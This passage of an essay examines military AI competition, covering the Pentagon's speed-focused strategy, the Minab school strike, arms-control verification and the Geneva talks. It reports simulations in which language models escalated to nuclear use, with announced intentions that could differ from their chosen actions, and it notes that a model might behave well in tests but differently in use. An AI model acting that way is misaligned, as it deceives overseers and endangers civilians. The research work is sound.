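Brundage expected the stakes to rise as governments adopted the technology. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that makes speed its main principle. He calls military AI a race and tells senior leaders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which could mean making AI do what people intend or getting different offices to agree.

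Hegseth's orders require the department's AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, alongside contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Officials must approach risk as if the country were at war. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

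Seven flagship projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Managers must report each month on how quickly they deploy and update these systems. Hegseth also orders measurements of how much people use AI and how it affects their missions, but the unclassified text contains no order to count errors or accidents.

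The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires by law, such as realistic trials before a major weapon goes into full production. But the rule that people must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force comes from a department directive. The memorandum's wording would allow the board to waive that rule too, although Hegseth does not mention the rule.

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic weapons trials, from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside those services now check the results. Frequent updates make independent testing harder. If a supplier releases a new model every two months and a full evaluation takes four, two newer models will be out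 by the time testers finish with the first.

Hegseth's orders are better evidence of the pressure than Brundage's examples, because he gives the race as his reason. But they don't show that any systems are unsafe. Some of the delays he wants to remove are wasteful, as Steckler's account of military adoption shows, and a board that cleared away duplicate paperwork would do no harm.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

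Hegseth's strategy also required that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons without any human involvement.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case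 continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department was also planning to add Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. A supplier that insists on limits can therefore lose the work to one that asks for fewer, just as a careful team loses in the race model. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The government has a fair point about who should decide on lawful operations, but only testing could settle Amodei's claim about reliability.

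### Why armed forces might resist

Armed forces have their own reasons to want such testing. Horowitz (2026), who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office until 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries want their systems to work. He points out that difficulty in validating AI has been a major obstacle to American forces adopting it. A military that expects an algorithm to fail has little reason to rely on it, whatever its rivals do. Commanders also dislike giving up control, most of all over nuclear weapons.

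Delaying the adoption of new weapons can also lead to deaths. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the faster breech-loading and repeating ones, although the newer designs were ready. Horowitz cites research finding that this probably hurt the army's performance. People also make fatal mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained, so keeping a person in charge is not always the safer choice.

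The desire for reliable weapons protects best against frequent failures that soldiers notice at once, as with Ukraine's drones. It protects less well against faults that appear only in a rare crisis or harm somebody else. An army that wants a working system can also fail to notice that it lacks one, as the US Army did for years with the Shadow drone. Armies cannot observe a nuclear early-warning algorithm handling many real attacks, so engineers would have to train it on simulations. Its worst error might occur before any other important error had revealed the fault.

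### Decisions at machine speed

A state that tests every weapon thoroughly may still feel that it has to remove people from decisions. If its opponent's software chooses targets in seconds, an officer who takes ten minutes to approve each response may lose the battle. Horowitz worries that a government that expected to lose a conventional war before it had time to think might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack rather than after the first explosion. It might also give local commanders advance authority to fire them.

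Brundage describes a possible result as a "flash war", which automated systems start and escalate before anyone understands what is happening. Suppose two drone fleets respond to each other so quickly that they make one move a second between them, and a human needs five minutes to step in. By then, they will have made 300 moves. If each move carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious misreading, the chance of at least one is 26 percent. If people approved each move and allowed one a minute, the fleets would make only five moves in that time, and the chance would be 0.5 percent. Real errors would not be independent, and commanders could program their drones to hold back, but speed clearly gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

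A human can also be present without having time to judge. In Brundage's account of a flash war, officers rely too heavily on AI recommendations, and he warns that hotlines between governments may be too slow to stop such a war. Horowitz writes that people under time pressure tend to make snap judgements.

In the best-known case of a human catching such a mistake, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, and any automated warning can fail in this way. AI adds a new danger if officers trust it more than Petrov trusted his computer, or if a government removes the officers.

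But AI could also slow such a crisis down by giving leaders more time to decide. If it confirmed a launch in one minute instead of five, a leader would have four more minutes, which Horowitz thinks could reduce the pressure for a hasty strike. The effect therefore depends largely on whether a government uses faster detection to give its leaders more time or to automate the response.

### Maven and the school in Minab

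The 2026 war with Iran is the most important recent evidence of how speed affects human checks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At that rate, 20 teams checking targets in parallel would have had about half an hour for each. Planners probably chose many of the targets before the war, so the checks may have taken longer or involved fewer teams.

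On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 children were killed. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (October 2026).

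The error began with how people kept intelligence records. American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (September 2026), which cited US media accounts. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

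The same accounts say that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Palantir has also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). If both accounts are right, these staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised to provide.

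Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but it also relays Bloomberg's finding that staffing cuts contributed to the strike, including cuts to the office meant to protect civilians. Those cuts may have mattered as much as the software. Outdated information can also cause such a strike without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed an old map. Maven may have increased the number of targets each analyst could approve, leaving less time to notice that one of them was a school.

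AI's exact role is disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be true, but a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has no time or reason to question the recommendation. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

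The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a review of the intelligence. An investigation that began in March was still unpublished in late November, so outsiders cannot check the leaked findings. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

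The Minab case is better evidence about speed than about rivalry, because Iran was not competing with the United States for the lead in AI and the Pentagon did not need Maven's speed to stay ahead of an Iranian equivalent. If commanders accepted weak checks when fighting a much less powerful opponent, they would be more tempted to do so against China.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate a nuclear crisis to study how AI would behave, since nobody can safely observe this in a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

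In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

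At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model crossed a threshold in its 14 appearances, where a game against itself counts as two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
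| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents turned two of its lesser nuclear actions into all-out war. No model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the 30 options allowed one. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons every time in those games and won 75 percent of them. When there was no deadline, it used the weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

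The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and it faced only a written description of the millions of deaths that would restrain a real leader. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

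Models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often in a larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

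Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time and gave no score for winning, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. Their most worrying finding is that a model asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

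These experiments are poor predictions of what a government would do, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. The experiments are better evidence about testing, because they show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, the wording or another attempt. A quick evaluation in calm conditions may therefore miss the behaviour that matters most, and replacing the model within 30 days of each new release would leave little time to look for it.

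### How experience changes the risk

Horowitz expects the danger to change as armed forces gain experience. At first, enthusiasm runs ahead of what the technology can do. People then develop automation bias, trusting a machine over their own judgement or better evidence. In one experiment he cites, people monitoring a system did better without help than with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report, and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. In 2003, American Patriot crews trusted a faulty identification system and shot down friendly aircraft.

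After accidents and disappointments, people can trust the technology less than it deserves. Officers might then ignore an AI system that correctly recognises a false alarm. With more training and use, expectations should match performance, a stage that Horowitz calls calibration. Some distrust may still be useful at that stage, because an officer who doubts a good missile-warning system is more likely to catch its rare errors.

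He presents this sequence as a theory and says there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear systems to test it. The theory also assumes that people have time to learn what a system does well. An operator who has worked with one model for six months knows some of its weaknesses, but a replacement may have different ones. Monthly updates could keep an armed force in the dangerous early stage, even though each new model is better than the last. Longer testing would slow adoption, but it would give engineers and operators a chance to learn each new model's weaknesses.

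Horowitz argues that a state confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can keep slow, human procedures, while a state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes has more reason to automate. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do this, and that authoritarian leaders might also prefer machines to officers who could disobey. Some of the pressure to remove human judgement therefore comes from a rival's behaviour. If American advances in AI made China doubt that its missiles would survive an attack, China would have a reason to give machines more control over them, and the American lead would make the United States less safe.

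## Why limits on military AI are hard to agree and verify

A limit that bound both sides would relieve some of this pressure. China could more comfortably keep people in charge of its missiles if it knew the United States had accepted limits too, and neither country would fall behind by testing its weapons properly. But each would want proof that the other was complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that existing arms control methods cannot yet supply such proof for AI, because they depend on physical measurements.

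### Four obstacles to checking software

Inspectors can count missiles because each one is a large object that needs a factory, a crew and a launcher. Even when two missiles look the same from the outside, inspectors can usually find something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of one such pair, the Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons the warheads gave off.

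Trained models offer inspectors nothing comparable. A model's owner can copy it in hours at almost no cost, so a government could delete a forbidden targeting program in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a disk. Even an honest count of copies would be of little use, because one copy can equip a whole fleet. The nearest equivalent to a neutron detector would be a way to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers are trying to develop one, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the results would not yet convince all AI experts, let alone a suspicious government.

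Civilian and military systems also look alike. Claude writes code for companies, and it reportedly ran inside the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran. An inspector who found it on a server would not know which kind of work it did. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two scholars in Shanghai, write in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of AI in US Armaments on China-US Strategic Stability") that military software can be hidden in ordinary computing infrastructure, where traditional inspections would miss it. They find attack and defence just as hard to separate. A drone can watch a border or bomb a base, and an AI-assisted missile defence might also help a government to launch its own missiles on warning of an attack.

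A software update can change what a weapon does overnight. If a treaty required a person to approve every attack, a drone might implement that rule as a single setting, which its operator could switch off hours after inspectors confirmed it. A treaty protects its members only if they can discover a violation and respond before the violator gains from it. Building a secret missile force takes years, which gives other states many chances to detect it with satellites and spies, but a state that had prepared forbidden software could send it to ten thousand drones on the first night of a war.

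Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by examining the software itself, but they would learn military secrets in the process. To check whether a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian, they would have to show it many pictures and record how it classifies them. An enemy could learn from the results which nets, paints and decoys fool the drone. If the software came from a commercial model, the inspected country would also be exposing one of its companies' most valuable products.

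Ding and Jiang add that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas companies developed modern AI and profit by spreading it. More parties therefore have to agree, and more could break the agreement. Their suggestion that systems designed for robustness might hide their abilities from inspectors is weaker, because robustness means that software keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, which doesn't involve hiding what it can do.

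Ding and Jiang worry most about how governments react to what they cannot see. States arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. A rival can normally calm such fears by showing that its intentions are defensive or by opening its hardware to inspection, but AI makes both difficult. Ding and Jiang blame the United States for this opacity and want global rules, yet their first recommendation is that China improve its AI-enabled forces. An American strategist facing the same uncertainty about China could reasonably recommend the same for the United States, which would leave both countries with more weapons and no better information.

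### The dead zone and the AI cartel

Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why these obstacles are worse in combination. Their theory, which they set out in a 2023 article and apply to AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is part of the armed forces and the economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely, which exposes a great deal about the armed forces and the economy when the technology is used throughout both.

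| | Confined to a narrow niche | Spread through the army and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Missile silos: satellites can count them | Large warships: observers can tell them from merchant ships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Uranium enrichment: inspectors must enter, but only a few plants | AI: inspectors would have to look almost everywhere |

The examples other than AI are illustrations. In uranium enrichment, the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. But a country has few such plants and reveals little else by opening them. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", where an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal military and economic secrets to a rival, so governments refuse it.

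They propose making AI's military uses recognisable while leaving AI itself alone, which would move AI up a row in the table. A group of leading states and companies, an "AI cartel", would set and enforce standards such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for compliant products and help cover compliance costs, and companies that stayed out could lose access to profitable markets. The volume's editors praise the idea for turning a seemingly insoluble technical problem into a political one.

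The political problem is also severe. Hegseth's strategy gives the US armed forces 30 days to field a new commercial model, which is possible only because the military version is nearly the same as the civilian one. Distinct hardware would slow this down. A watermark can show that a system is military, but a cheat would leave it off, so a system without one is not necessarily civilian. States outside the cartel could download open-weight models. The companies would also have to stay united. When Anthropic insisted on its own limits in February 2026, the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within hours.

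A cartel seems most workable where military hardware already differs from civilian hardware, as in nuclear command systems. It would do least to limit cheap military drones, which use the same cameras, chips and motors as civilian ones.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers, held their first meeting on autonomous weapons. The convention now has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A formal expert group began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

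Disagreement over what to regulate caused part of the delay. In 2018 China proposed a definition covering weapons that are lethal, act without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons only in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

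Two months later, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference could have started treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he now urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text became weaker. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put alternatives beside key words, including "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday afternoon somebody proposed a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that was.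 At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether it is binding only after the group has drafted it. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, though in Løvold's account the last objections came from Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

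Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The group now has a task and a deadline, but Russia and the United States can each veto whatever it writes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, enough to write a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did with landmines. Such a treaty might shame countries that stayed out, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons unless they joined.

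### Votes and summits outside the convention

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted for the first such resolution in 2023 but voted with Russia against the one in 2025. In 2026, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

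A series of summits on responsible military AI has had the opposite problem. Governments can choose whether to sign the summits' texts, none of which is binding, yet fewer have signed over time. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the two leading powers, the United States and China, did not.

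### The speed of diplomacy and the speed of updates

The talks in Geneva have lasted longer than GPT models have existed. The table compares the next two years of talks with processes from earlier sections.

| Process | Time it takes | How many fit into two years |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the Zvook listening network for a new drone | about 1 week | about 100 |
| A new Russian drone modification | 2–3 months | 8–12 |
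| A Ukrainian countermeasure | 4–6 months | 4–6 |
| Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 | about 8 months | 3 |

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, count the speed of AI development among the main differences from nuclear arms control, because the technology may have advanced before negotiators finish. They think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

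The mismatch affects some rules more than others. A rule that named a type of sensor or a size of model could be obsolete before states ratified it, but a rule that a person must approve each attack on human beings would mean the same thing after ten drone redesigns. Unfortunately, most rules that inspectors could check are about hardware, because inspectors can hardly observe the human decisions that most lasting rules cover.

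### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest agreement between the United States and China on military AI came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or provide a way to check it. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May for their first government talks on AI, but no second round followed before Biden left office.

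Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on new AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials recommended such talks because Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a good reason to disclose very little.

The first steps came through economic channels, when Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which match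 closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

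Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced a broader principle than the one from Lima. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". Elsewhere in the same interview, he referred only to "major" military actions and operations.

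If the principle covers any decision, a person would have to judge every strike like those Maven helped plan in Iran. If it covers only major operations, a general could approve the whole campaign once and leave the rest to software. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A side that feared being too slow would have a strong reason to define "major" narrowly.

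Experts have been talking unofficially for longer. In *From Geneva*, a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue about AI and national security. *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026 and which has an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security. It concerns what people may do with AI rather than how much of it a country may have. The two presidents have also focused on how AI is used, which avoids the problem of counting software but still leaves the problem of checking behaviour.

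*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) finds the US and Chinese governments' stated principles compatible in spirit. A US directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and Beijing wants military AI to remain under human control. But Qi, who teaches at Peking University, doubts that recognising a common danger is enough to overcome suspicion. Each country wants to use AI to change the balance in its favour, so their rivalry is harder to calm than one between states that only want to protect what they have.

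### What inspectors could check

**Chips and data centres.** Large data centres are the most visible part of AI, and inspectors could count the chips in them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips are used for. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the owner's declared training history. If a forbidden project used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 declared chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

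A cheat would therefore use undeclared chips, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, but smugglers have already got many past American export controls. In a 2025 RAND report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work without exposing its contents. The methods include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. A violator would have to defeat several methods at once, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

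A limit on computing power would gradually become less effective as AI models came to need less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would have to inspect more civilian data centres. Such a limit also cannot cover the small models that run on a drone's $50 guidance module.

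States could declare which of their weapons attack without human approval, and inspectors could sometimes tell from the hardware that a declaration was false. A drone with no remote-control equipment, such as Russia's V2U, probably flies without a remote pilot. But a drone with a radio link might still attack without waiting for permission, so inspectors could not confirm that a person controls it.

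Records of attacks could help verify limits on military AI. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the human decision, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If investigators later requested the record, they could use the fingerprint to detect any changes. This method would still work after software updates because it checks records of human decisions rather than the software. However, a state could cheat by having software generate the approvals, and investigators would usually learn of a violation only after an attack.

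A requirement for human approval of nuclear launches would be hard to verify. Inspectors could watch officers receive an order, check its codes and turn their keys in an exercise, but they could not prove that no other launch system existed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for sending launch orders after an attack, and the Western public learned of it only after the Cold War. Governments are also unlikely to show a rival how their nuclear command works, since the rival could use the knowledge to disable it.

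Even if governments honestly kept the promise made in Lima, it might mean little. Ding and Jiang expect time pressure and automation bias to make leaders in a nuclear crisis rely on a machine's judgement. They cite operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, who reported doing almost nothing except approving its output. Qi points out that AI enters command systems at many places besides the final launch decision. Fast iteration is not much of a threat to the promise, because the launch procedure changes slowly, but it could weaken the promise indirectly if governments kept updating the software that warns of an attack.

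Commanders' reluctance to let machines control nuclear weapons helps most in agreeing and verifying limits, because a promise that a state wants to keep anyway needs less verification.

Two countries could agree that a weapon must pass certain tests before use. Qi suggests that China and the United States might one day share some of their testing practices, which would reveal less than sharing the systems themselves. An inspector could watch a test, record a fingerprint of the software, and later check that a fielded weapon still used the same version. But a party could cheat by training the system on the expected test cases. A model might also behave well in tests but differently in use, a risk that Fujimoto and Benz say arms control should address.

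Fast iteration is the biggest problem, because every update changes the fingerprint and cancels the certificate. A four-month approval could double the time Ukraine needs for a countermeasure, and no army at war would accept such a delay. States might instead certify only the parts that rarely change, such as the code that prevents a drone from attacking outside a set area. They could then update the drone's target recognition every week, but inspectors would know less about what it would attack inside that area.

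**Incident hotlines.** A hotline needs no inspectors and exposes few secrets, which probably explains why Washington and Beijing have got further with it than with anything else. Qi wants officials to use it only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to settle blame or end a crisis. Each side would quickly report when the incident happened, what was affected, how sure it was of the source, whether the signals might have been faked, and what it had done to contain the problem.

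The other side could lie over a hotline or refuse to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore emphasises regular contact before anything goes wrong. New models and weapons would not make the hotline obsolete, because it connects people. It would be too slow to stop a flash war, but officials could use it in the minutes and hours that follow, when leaders have to decide whether to treat a malfunction as an attack.

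## What has slowed earlier arms races and could slow this one

Most arms races have ended without a war between the competitors. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) listed 13 since 1840, of which only the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union was still under way. According to a table in the 1987 reprint, five of the other twelve ended in war, three ended in agreements to limit arms, and four petered out. Four of the five that ended in war ended in the Second World War, so the twelve cases are not all independent. Still, governments have brought arms races under control, and how they did it gives some idea of what might work for AI.

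### Why new weapons can even out a race

Huntington thought that races in quality were less likely to end in war than races in quantity. In a race in quantity, each state adds more of the same, as France and Germany did with soldiers before 1914. The side with more resources pulls ahead permanently, and the burden on taxpayers and conscripts grows until people want to end the race, by negotiation or by war. In a race in quality, each state replaces its weapons with better ones. An innovation devalues what the leader has already built, so Huntington compared this to a series of sprints, "each beginning from a fresh starting line", and expected rivals to stay roughly equal.

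The British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, with its uniform armament of big guns, made all earlier battleships obsolete, including 63 British ones and 26 German ones. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve ships of the new type and Germany nine, a much narrower gap than in the older ships. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the ship through, accepted this because other navies were planning similar ships and Britain would at least have a head start. British naval spending initially fell despite the change, from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million five years later.

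But Britain and Germany were soon competing on numbers again. Germany's strength in the new ships peaked at 64 percent of Britain's in 1911, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, then accepted a ratio of 16 to 10 in Britain's favour. Two years later the countries were at war. Huntington blames the war on the races in quantity between the two European alliances, but he also notes that the German fleet had driven Britain towards France and Russia, so the naval race may have helped to cause the war even if it had already died down.

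Glaser uses a different test in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* He argues that a race makes war unnecessarily likely when arming is a poor way for the state to protect itself, whether the weapons are new or just more numerous.

With AI, the main difficulty is that rivals may not start each new round of the race level. Huntington gave two reasons why nobody keeps a lead in quality. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and a new weapon takes years to go from design to mass production, which gives the rival time to learn of it and respond. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries in cryptography fit the first reason. The second hardly applies to software, which a state can copy to thousands of machines overnight. AI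 can also help to design its successor, which a battleship could not. If this effect is strong enough, the winner of one round will start the next one ahead.

Huntington also believed that war is most likely just before one side overtakes the other. Rapid innovation could produce many such moments.

### Four agreements

**Battleships, 1922.** After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began building new battle fleets at enormous cost. The Washington Naval Treaty fixed their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because it could not outbuild the United States. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American code-breakers had also read the Japanese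 government's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew how far Japan would give way.

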